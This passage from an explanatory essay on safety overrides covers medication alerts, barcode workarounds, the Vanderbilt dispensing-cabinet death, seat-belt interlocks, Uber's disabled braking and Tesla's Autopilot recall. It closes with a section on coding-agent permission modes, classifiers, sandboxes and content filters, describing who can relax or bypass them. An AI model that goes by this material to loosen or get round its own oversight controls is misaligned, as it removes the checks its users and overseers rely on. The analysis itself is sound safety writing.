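In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues collected studies published between 2000 and 2004. In most of them, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. They paid more attention to overdose warnings, and in one study overrode only 27% of the alerts for serious overdoses. Severity made less difference for drug interaction alerts. In a study of 24,034 orders, doctors overrode 89% of alerts about the most serious interactions and 85% of those about the least serious. In another, where alerts covered only seven life-threatening interactions, they overrode 57%.

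Override rates are no lower in later studies. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts, and cites other recent studies with rates of 91%, 94% and 96%.

An override rate depends heavily on which alerts a hospital chooses to show. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* covers a hospital that sorts its alerts into three levels:

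| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |
| All | 123,914 | 40,877 | 33.0% |

Doctors went ahead with the prescription after 67% of all these alerts. If the hospital deleted the reminders, this share would fall to 44%, even though doctors would prescribe almost exactly as before. Deleting them might still be sensible because it would save doctors time, but the lower rate would not show that patients were safer. The differences between the levels also have more than one cause, since the hospital assigned different kinds of prescribing problem to each level.

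Clinicians override some narrowly targeted alerts less often than broader ones. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40%, with no sign of growing alert fatigue.

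Most of those overrides involved patients who had taken such a painkiller before. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts about these patients, compared with 4% of the other alerts (37 of 949, calculated from the published figures). A clinician may know that a patient has already taken the drug without trouble, which a genetic alert does not take into account.

In one study in the 2006 review, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. The most important reason doctors gave for overriding was *alert fatigue*, the tiredness that comes from too many irrelevant or repeated warnings. In one survey, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them.

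Some alerts are a nuisance because their design is faulty rather than because the hazard is rare. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that tells staff to check a new patient's list of home medicines. It also appears when a doctor opens the list before the pharmacists have finished their part of the work, and the doctor can do nothing useful except close it.

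### How many overrides were justified

A doctor may be right to override an alert. In two of the studies that van der Sijs reviewed, 36.5% and 39% of the alerts were false positives. In one of these studies, reviewers also examined overrides of valid alerts and agreed with the doctor in 95.6% of cases. A doctor might know that the patient had tolerated the drug combination before, plan to watch for side effects, or have no good alternative.

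The 95.6% figure comes from one study, and expert reviewers may share the assumptions of the doctors they are judging. Still, the figure is a good reason not to treat a high override rate as proof of carelessness. Bates, another researcher, proposed that hospitals aim for a rate no higher than 40%, but did not explain how he chose that number.

In the three studies in the review that looked for harm, patients had adverse events after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Many drugs cause side effects even when a doctor prescribes them correctly, so most of these events were probably not caused by bad decisions. Preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in another.

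If 0.8% of overrides led to preventable harm at a hospital where doctors overrode 10,000 alerts a year, about 80 patients a year would suffer it. Doctors can therefore be right about nearly every alert they override and still make many harmful mistakes.

### Nurses who could not scan the barcode

Many hospitals have a second check at the bedside. The nurse scans a barcode on the medicine and another on the patient's wristband, and the computer sounds an alarm if they do not match the order. If the scan fails or the alarm seems wrong, the nurse can override the check and record a reason.

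Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied barcode checks on medication at five American hospitals. They observed and interviewed nurses, attended staff meetings and analysed a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Nurses overrode the check on the medicine for 10.3% of the doses in the logs, and the check on the patient in 4.2% of cases.

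The table lists some of the reasons that nurses recorded. The categories can overlap.

| Reason | Medicine overrides | Patient overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Scan failed, cause not specified | 24,620 | 318 |
| Medicine barcode missing or unreadable | 5,062 | – |
| Wristband missing or unreadable | – | 3,631 |
| Flat battery, broken scanner or other equipment failure | 575 | 1,334 |
| Scanning slower or harder than another method | 35 | 12 |
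| All overrides with a classifiable reason | 31,772 | 6,035 |

Equipment caused many of the problems. Barcodes were torn, smudged or covered by other labels, including reminders to scan the barcode. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some batteries failed, so staff kept them all charging continually, which made them fail sooner. One hospital group had to replace the batteries in every machine. Some computer carts were too big for patients' rooms.

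Many of these overrides were situational violations, such as when a patient needed medicine but had no wristband to scan. Haste probably caused more overrides than the counts show, because nurses chose the reasons themselves, and it is easier to report a scanner failure than to admit being in a hurry.

The logs also do not capture some of the most dangerous workarounds. Nurses fixed copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes, carts and their own belts, and scanned these instead of the wristbands. The computer then recorded a correct scan even if the nurse was standing beside the wrong patient. The share of doses given without a proper check was therefore higher than the logs show. Some staff also muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients, as managers on the Deepwater Horizon reportedly inhibited alarms to let the crew sleep.

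*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review, still lists missing barcodes, unavailable devices and poor network connections among the obstacles.

### A trial of an alert that was hard to override

A hard stop is one possible remedy when doctors override most soft stops. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) reports a trial of something close to one at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. The alert was meant to keep doctors from combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. In an account by Penn Medicine, the university health system that ran the trial, Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

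The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. For one group, the computer blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The other group kept the existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened. Between August 2006 and February 2007, clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and 342 of them set off an alert.

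The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%). After adjustment, the hard-stop group's odds of going ahead with the combination were 0.12 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain it.

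The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because the new alert had delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others, all of whom needed treatment immediately. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported that the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four patients came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the alert would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

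If the hard-stop group had behaved like the control group, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have succeeded. The new alert therefore stopped roughly 85 extra orders and delayed treatment for four patients, or about one delay for every 21 extra orders. If a delay did as much harm on average as a serious bleed, the alert would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than one serious bleed for every 21 extra orders stopped. If a delay did a tenth as much harm, the threshold would be one in about 210.

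With only four delays, the true rate could easily be a quarter of this estimate or more than twice as high. The ten-minute limit adds further uncertainty, because a pharmacist might have persuaded a doctor in the control group to change an order an hour later, which would not have counted as a success. The main result also does not distinguish good decisions from bad ones, because a doctor who gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed would have counted as a success.

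The researchers had also chosen an interaction for which a hard stop was unusually easy to defend. Hard stops on less dangerous combinations would probably prevent less harm for each delay they caused. Some patients need both drugs. Penn Medicine said that about 300 patients a year received them together at its hospitals, and gave HIV patients as an example of when this can be appropriate.

A hard stop needs a quick override even when its information is accurate, because a rule about two drugs cannot take account of everything a doctor knows about a patient. The Philadelphia alert was correct about the interaction, unlike the stall protection on Lufthansa 1829, which pushed the nose down because its readings were false. Clinicians could override the alert, and they ordered the drug again after 83 of the 194 alerts, but the inconvenience that made the alert effective probably also contributed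 to the delays.

### The wrong drug from a cabinet at Vanderbilt

Nurses often collect medicines from an *automated dispensing cabinet*, a set of computer-controlled locked drawers. Normally, the nurse opens a patient's profile and selects a drug that a pharmacist has approved for that patient. In an emergency, an override lets the nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order.

On 26 December 2017, a 75-year-old woman with bleeding in the brain was waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her, so a doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. A nurse instead gave her vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), an inspection report from the federal agency that runs Medicare,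 describes how this happened.

A pharmacist approved the Versed, a sedative, at 2:49 p.m. The nurse told inspectors that she searched for it in the patient's profile and could not find it. She switched to the override setting, typed "VE" and chose the first drug on the list, while explaining another task to a trainee. The cabinet showed generic names unless the user selected brand names, so her search brought up vecuronium but not Versed. This may also explain why she could not find Versed in the profile, where it had been available for ten minutes.

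She then missed several warnings. The screen displayed a warning in a red box that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial's cap read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". She had to mix the powdered drug with liquid, which Versed does not require. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but did not check the name again. The radiology department did not yet have barcode scanners, so no computer compared the vial with the order.

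The nurse gave the injection and left. Technicians could see the patient on camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. A porter found her unresponsive, and staff called the emergency team at 3:29 p.m., half an hour after the nurse took the drug from the cabinet. The patient died early the next morning.

The override saved no waiting time because the pharmacist had already approved the right drug. It removed a different protection, the profile that limited the nurse to drugs ordered for this patient. She seems to have used the override to get around a search that was not working. The operator at Formosa Plastics probably made a similar error when he mistook a working interlock for a stuck valve.

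Hospital policy allowed staff to take a drug before a pharmacist's review only if a delay would harm the patient, and this patient was in no immediate danger. The schedule added some pressure because radiology had a full day and staff intended to send the patient back to her ward if nobody could bring the sedative. Radiology's own nurses had declined to give it because they thought she would need monitoring afterwards.

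CMS did not say how many overrides there were at Vanderbilt, so its report cannot establish how routine they were. It quoted a medication-safety specialist who said that hospital staff sometimes used overrides without a doctor's order. At another American hospital in 2019, staff told inspectors that cabinet overrides were "voluminous" and had been for years, and that the hospital did not track them. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on dispensing cabinets, lists queues and confusion about which overrides are allowed among the causes of unnecessary overrides. Nurses who see the red box every day will probably stop reading it.

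### The dispute over blame

Prosecutors charged the nurse with homicide. *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors*, from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, argued that prosecution would not prevent future errors and would lead staff to hide them. *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), held that such an error could happen anywhere because many hospitals have the same weaknesses, particularly in how they use dispensing cabinets.

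A Vanderbilt official disagreed, telling the inspectors that the nurse had gone past "numerous" safety points. The criticism is fair, because reading the name on the vial would have prevented the death, and the cabinet did not stop her from reading it.

The nurse chose vecuronium by mistake, so the threat of punishment could not have prevented that choice, just as it could not have prevented the operators' mistake at Three Mile Island. Her failure to check the label is harder to classify. If she knew she was skipping the check, it was a violation, and a penalty might influence other nurses. If she was distracted, it was another error.

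The inspection report supports ECRI's point about openness. As soon as a colleague noticed the name on the vial, the nurse told the doctors treating the patient that she had made a mistake, and she filed an incident report that afternoon. The hospital said it told the family about a possible medication error, but it did not report the death to the state as a medication error. The medical examiner's office heard only that there might have been an error, not which drug was involved, and declined to investigate. The hospital would have had more difficulty learning what had happened without the nurse's admission, and prosecuting a nurse who admits a mistake gives other nurses a reason to stay silent about theirs.

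The hospital also faced losing its Medicare agreement with CMS on 9 December 2018, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after fatal medication error*. Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018) reported that the agency accepted a plan of correction on 29 November. The plan included closer monitoring of patients given high-risk drugs, compulsory training, and weekly checks of patients' records for three months.

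Vanderbilt had already removed vecuronium from the drugs nurses could take by override. It left rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the list because emergency teams need it immediately. The inspectors criticised the hospital for not adding further safeguards to overrides of such drugs. The hospital replied that delay could also harm patients. The Philadelphia trial shows that this concern is real, but it does not justify giving a nurse who wants a sedative the same access as a team resuscitating a patient.

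### Fewer alerts and narrower overrides

The review of dispensing cabinets proposes making override access depend on the reason for it. For example, a cabinet could release a paralysing drug only after the nurse selected "breathing tube". A resuscitation team could do this in a second or two, while a nurse looking for a sedative would probably notice that something was wrong. The review also recommends that doctors write prescriptions promptly, so that nurses have less need to override. These suggestions are sensible, but the review presents them only as possible remedies, without claiming that they have been proven to reduce errors.

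*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 prescribing alerts per admission. Reviewers judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and improved acceptance.

A 75% cut would leave about 12 alerts per admission. If the hospital kept all the significant ones, roughly four per admission, one alert in three would be significant instead of one in 12. But the review is citing another team's result, and it credits van der Sijs's range of 49% to 96% to different researchers, so its figures warrant some caution. Fewer alerts and better acceptance also do not show that fewer patients were harmed.

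Choosing which alerts to remove takes more than counting overrides. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) found that switching off interaction alerts hospital-wide was problematic because drug knowledge varied among doctors and patient monitoring varied among departments. An alert that a specialist overrides every day may be new to a junior doctor on another ward. The researchers also questioned whether it was safe to suppress alerts for some of the reasons given.

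They suggested studying alerts tailored to the clinician's knowledge or specialty, and warnings that do not interrupt the doctor while the patient's test results stay within limits. In the earlier review, van der Sijs also proposed sending less urgent alerts to pharmacists or nurses, who could check them once a day. This would interrupt doctors less, but a pharmacist with a long list of mostly irrelevant warnings could become just as tired of them.

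## Cars: driver monitoring and emergency braking switched off

In August 1973, US regulators began requiring almost every new car to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the driver and any front-seat passenger had fastened their seat belts. The requirement lasted about 14 months. This hard stop applied to far more people than the nearly hard stop that the Philadelphia hospitals tried on fewer than 2,000 clinicians.

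### The seat-belt interlock

At the time, only 12% to 15% of people wore seat belts, according to *Buckling Up* (2004), a Transportation Research Board study for Congress. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, preferred air bags or belts that closed by themselves, but these were not ready. In 1972 it let manufacturers fit a warning light and buzzer instead. Drivers silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind the seat, or by knotting it so that it could not wind back.

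NHTSA hoped the interlock would end these tricks. Sensors checked that the driver sat down before fastening the belt, so a belt left permanently buckled no longer counted as fastened. But the engine would still start if the driver pulled the belt out more than four inches (10 centimetres) without latching it.

The interlock also inconvenienced people who were doing nothing dangerous, since they could not idle the engine or creep along a driveway without fastening a belt. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* adds that a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. Manufacturers had provided an override button for starting the car when the interlock was faulty, but it sometimes failed too. In some cars, an owner could disable the system by unplugging one connector.

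A company in North Carolina sold a device called BELT-MATE by post for $4.98 to defeat the seat-belt interlock. In its sales letter, the company mentioned the nuisance of buckling up a bowling ball and claimed that a shoulder belt could injure a child. A New Jersey man who received the letter complained to his congressman, who passed the complaint to NHTSA. Schneider (1974), in *FMVSS INTERPRETATION*, replied that the agency could stop a dealer from disconnecting the interlock as part of a sale, but that its authority over a car ended when the first owner bought it. He called the trade in such devices "reprehensible" but had no remedy against it.

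### How many drivers got past it

Researchers could count how many drivers were wearing seat belts from the roadside, so they didn't have to ask for estimates as the German factory surveys did. A 1975 study that the Transportation Research Board describes made these counts at 138 sites in and around six US cities.

| Model year | Device | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | None | 23% |
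| 1972 | Light and buzzer | 25% |
| 1973 | Light and buzzer | 28% |
| 1974 | Interlock | 59% |

In NHTSA's own count in 19 cities, belt use rose from 28% in 1973 cars to 67% in 1974 cars. Between 33% and 41% of drivers were therefore unbelted in cars that were not supposed to start unless they buckled up. Not all of them had defeated the interlock. Some may have taken the belt off after starting the car and put up with the warning sound, or used the four-inch gap.

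Even so, belt use more than doubled. The Board estimates that a belt cuts the risk of death for people in the front seats of a car by about 45%. If a share *u* of drivers wear belts, the average risk is 1 − 0.45*u* times the risk with no belts. Raising *u* from 28% to between 59% and 67% would then reduce drivers' deaths by 16% to 20%. The real reduction was probably smaller, because people who refuse to wear belts tend to have more crashes, and some of the drivers in the 1975 study wore only a lap belt. But the estimate shows that a safeguard can save many lives even if a third of users bypass it.

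The gain was already shrinking as more owners disconnected the interlock. NHTSA had some warning of this from the one study it funded before imposing the rule. Drivers of rental cars with an interlock wore belts on 56% of trips, compared with about 50% for those with only a light and buzzer, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

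The light and buzzer considerably increased seat belt use in rental cars, but an earlier study of privately owned cars found no significant effect. Rental cars were a poor place to test a device that people might disconnect. Someone who has a car for two days has less reason to look for the connector under the seat than an owner who would otherwise put up with the device for years.

### How Congress ended the requirement

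Members of Congress received a lot of angry mail about the interlock. The House voted 339 to 49 to abolish the requirement, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*. The final law, dated 27 October 1974, barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a warning that sounded for more than eight seconds. It also allowed owners and dealers to remove existing interlocks.

NHTSA then required a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. It tested this warning on rental cars at Phoenix airport and found no measurable difference in belt use, with 13.1% of drivers who had the warning wearing lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those who had none. The device that Congress had in effect replaced with this warning had doubled belt use.

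Some of the motorists' complaints were fair. The sensors were unreliable, the belts of the time were clumsy, and manufacturers had only about six months to prepare. NHTSA might have kept the requirement if it had first fixed the false detections and let people move a car slowly without a belt. Another possibility is the reminder that was most effective in the Phoenix study, which combined the short chime with a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, and checked that the driver had sat down first.

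Belt use eventually rose through state laws requiring belts and police enforcement of them, from about 14% in 1984 to about 75% in the early 2000s. The 1974 law still allowed manufacturers to fit interlocks voluntarily, but they remembered the reaction and avoided them. Ford instead introduced a reminder that chimed and flashed on and off for up to five minutes, and preliminary research found that it increased drivers' belt use by 7%. Much later, NHTSA reported to Congress on field tests meant to gauge public reaction to prototype interlocks.

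### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the employee's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she looked up only about a second before the impact.

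Volvo had built the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off automatically whenever Uber's software took control. Uber had designed this bypass into the system with Volvo's help, so nobody switched them off by hand on the night of the crash.

Volvo and Uber gave investigators two engineering reasons for switching off the car's emergency braking. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so each could misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake controller also had no way to prioritize one command over another if it received braking commands from both companies' systems.

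An earlier article in Fortune (2018) on the NTSB's preliminary findings gave a different reason, that Uber disabled Volvo's braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The two explanations may overlap, since a radar that misreads a signal could make the car brake unnecessarily. In its final report, however, the NTSB cited false alarms only as the reason for a different restriction, a one-second delay that Uber had built into its own software.

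### One second before hard braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very sudden increase in braking. It then held off braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The employee had a chance to take over during that second, but the software didn't play a sound to alert her when it began.

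Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which would make the car brake violently for something that was not there. This concern was reasonable, because a car that stops without reason on a busy road risks being hit from behind. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB's count does not show how many of these 25 followed sudden braking.

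After spending a second checking for a false alarm, the software braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Braking gently at that point is difficult to justify, because the software had already checked for a false alarm and a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower impact.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software did not calculate that the car would hit her until 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay used up all but 0.2 seconds of that time.

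Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the collision was already unavoidable within the limits Uber had set, so the software would only have sounded its alert and begun to slow the car gently a second earlier. The car was then about 22 metres (73 feet) away and travelling at 43 mph. If the software had instead braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed, including the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would by a rough calculation still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, compared with the actual 39. With the faster build-up that Uber permitted after the crash, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

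Volvo's system would probably have done better. In Volvo's simulations, it gave a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, partly because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulations assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the situation on a test track with a dummy and a standard XC90, and the car either stopped in time or slowed down considerably. Unlike the blocked turbine trip at Chernobyl, this disabled safeguard could well have prevented the death.

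### The employee as the remaining safeguard

Volvo's emergency braking was off and Uber's own was restricted, so Uber relied on the employee to compensate. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. It named the employee's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

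The NTSB also pointed out that people are very bad at watching for failures in automation, and that they get worse as the automation improves. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. An employee who had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode could easily have learned to expect an uneventful trip. Uber had also weakened the safeguard a few months earlier by reducing the crew of each car from two people to one. Uber recorded its employees on camera, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

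The one-second delay made sense only if the employee was already watching the road, and in that case she would probably have started braking long before the software detected the emergency. If she was not watching, the delay did nothing to get her attention, because the car gave no alert during it. An alert at the start of the delay might have annoyed her with false alarms, but it would not have made the car brake unnecessarily.

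### Interference, false alarms and a smooth ride

Some Uber employees explained the restrictions differently. In 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former members of the self-driving unit and examined internal emails. It reported that the unit's leaders feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, might close the unit, and wanted to impress him with a comfortable demonstration ride. In November 2017, the product team circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a large year-end demonstration.

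Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to make emergency manoeuvres, such as braking hard or swerving. They gave safety as the reason, writing that a sudden manoeuvre was dangerous if the employee did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

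The timing suggests that the demonstration had some influence, and one employee noted that gentler reactions would also make the ride smoother. But the engineers' explanation matches what Uber later told the NTSB about false alarms. Matousek and Bort reported in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress Khosrowshahi. This claim goes further than the engineers' email and relies on the judgement of anonymous sources.

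The two motives are hard to separate because either would have led to the same setting. Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars that November, so ordinary test runs had no passengers who needed a smooth ride. This slightly supports the engineers' explanation, although they could have been preparing the software for the demonstration.

The evidence about Volvo's braking is clearer. Both companies described the interference, and Uber later addressed the two problems they had named. The engineers' email was about Uber's own software, so it does not show that anyone disabled Volvo's system for comfort.

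The interference explains why Uber could not simply leave Volvo's braking on, but pressure for progress is a more plausible explanation for why it tested on public roads before solving the problem. Uber told the NTSB that using one employee per car allowed it to run more cars, and Business Insider's sources described bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had since abolished them.

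### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads on 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash. It had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority. Volvo's warning and braking now stayed on while Uber's software drove. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, allowed the brakes to act faster, and programmed the car to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact. Two employees rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

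Uber reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, whereas in Tempe it had tested at up to 45 mph. The slower tests are weak evidence of how often the car would brake unnecessarily at higher speeds. Better recognition probably mattered more than any change to the braking. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than four seconds before it, so the car did not need a last-second emergency stop.

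### Tesla's monitoring and a remedy drivers could reverse

Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly, with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. The car warns drivers who do not. The employee in Uber's car had a similar task, but Tesla's drivers are customers and have no supervisor to review recordings of their behavior.

NHTSA spent two years examining roughly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot had been on. It found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security and was easy to misuse, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), records that the agency and the company began a series of meetings on 16 October 2023, and that Tesla filed a recall on 12 December. The recall covered about 2 million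 cars. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

The remedy was a software update. According to Tesla's recall report, as quoted in a post on the forum Advanced Driving Hub, the update would add controls and alerts to encourage drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and pay attention.

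In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and immediately opened a new one, called a *recall query*, into whether the remedy worked. It did so because cars with the update were still crashing and its own preliminary tests had raised concerns. NHTSA also cited Tesla's statements that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

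PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes after the recall update. Judging whether the update helped would also require knowing how far the updated cars had travelled and how many crashes they would have had without it.

NHTSA's tests are more informative. When the camera was obscured, the agency could find no difference in when driver warnings began between cars with and without the update. This result does not apply to drivers who leave the camera clear, and the update may have done more for them.

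Making stricter monitoring opt-in is a weakness whatever the tests show. Drivers who look at their phones while Autopilot is on have the most reason to refuse it, so the owners who accept it are likely to include many who need it least. The driver also isn't always the owner. A parent might turn the stricter setting on, and a son or daughter who borrows the car could turn it off.

### Who could change the setting

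Owners could avoid the stricter monitoring in the optional part of Tesla's remedy by doing nothing, whereas drivers of 1974 cars had to take some action to escape the interlock, even if only pulling out a plug. The German researchers' question about what a worker gains by defeating a guard also applies to these owners. Autopilot is attractive partly because it lets drivers relax, and strict monitoring lets them relax less.

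Owners removed the seat-belt interlock one car at a time, so its effect faded gradually, and NHTSA had no power to restore it in cars already sold. When Congress then banned the requirement, the interlock disappeared from new cars as well. At Uber, one engineering decision turned off Volvo's emergency braking across the whole test fleet whenever the software was driving. The company could also restore it in every car with one redesign, without having to persuade individual drivers.

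Software updates give a regulator some of the power over cars already sold that NHTSA lacked in 1974. Tesla's recall could change cars built years before. But a manufacturer can relax the monitoring just as quickly with another update, and drivers may welcome it. NHTSA's question about updates outside the recall therefore matters, because a company may find it easier to withdraw a voluntary change than one it has promised to a regulator.

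A regulator could ask for the stricter monitoring to be on by default and let drivers turn it off for only one trip at a time. This would still be a soft stop, so it might avoid the public anger that ended the interlock. Some drivers would turn it off on every trip, but they would have to choose to each time, and anyone who borrowed the car would start with it on.

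## AI models and agents: permission prompts and adjustable safety settings

A *coding agent*, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer to carry out tasks the programmer describes in ordinary language. It can also delete the wrong files, publish private code or change a system that other people depend on, so the companies gave their agents a *permission prompt*, a request for the user's approval before an action.

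A permission prompt is a soft stop, because the action goes ahead if the user approves it. Approving a prompt is not a bypass, since the prompt exists to collect the user's decision. But a user who approves prompts without reading them is no better protected than one who has turned them off.

### Who can change the settings

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model called the *classifier*, rather than the user, reviews actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond the request. In bypass mode, almost every action runs without a prompt or review. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, where the agent cannot cause damage.

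On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on four of its subscription plans, and later extended this to every plan. Users can change the mode during a session. Administrators can choose a default for a whole organisation, or disable auto mode and bypass mode. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers, in which case new sessions start in Manual mode.

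Users can write a rule that forbids a particular action, and the rule applies even in bypass mode. A shared project's settings file cannot start a session in auto or bypass mode, but it can select a mode in which the agent edits the project's files without asking. Someone who shares a project can therefore still loosen the permission setting somewhat for others who open it.

OpenAI gives Codex users three common approval policies. The agent can ask before running any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave its *sandbox* (an area that limits which files and networks it can reach), or never ask. The user answers the prompts by default, but can have a second agent answer them. OpenAI removes some of these choices for its own staff. The configuration in *Running Codex safely* requires the agent to work inside the sandbox, which rules out full access.

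Cloud companies that rent out language models also add *content filters*, which block text that seems harmful. According to Microsoft's *Content filters*, every customer can adjust the severity level at which a filter acts, but customers need approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. In late 2025 only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones.

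| Setting | Who can relax it | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code permission mode | The user, or to some extent whoever shares a project | An administrator can disable auto and bypass modes |
| Codex approval policy | The user | An organisation can require the sandbox |
| Severity level of Microsoft's filters | Any customer | The filters stay on |
| Turning Microsoft's filters off | Existing managed customers | Microsoft has to approve |

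Content filters can also produce nuisance alarms. An answer on the support site Microsoft Learn explains that the default filters sometimes block legitimate text, especially text containing personal information, and recommends adjusting the severity levels. Another answer there advises a medical transcription service whose filters blocked phrases that clinicians needed. It recommends applying for modified filters, supporting the application with evidence that includes risk assessments and plans for full audit logs, and having clinicians continue to review the transcripts in the meantime. The clinicians' review is a compensating measure of the kind a well-run chemical plant would require.

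Microsoft sensibly separates adjusting a filter from removing it. A customer who gets too many false alarms can reduce them and keep the filter, while the pilots in Alaska could only silence their terrain alerts or put up with them.

### What a high approval rate means

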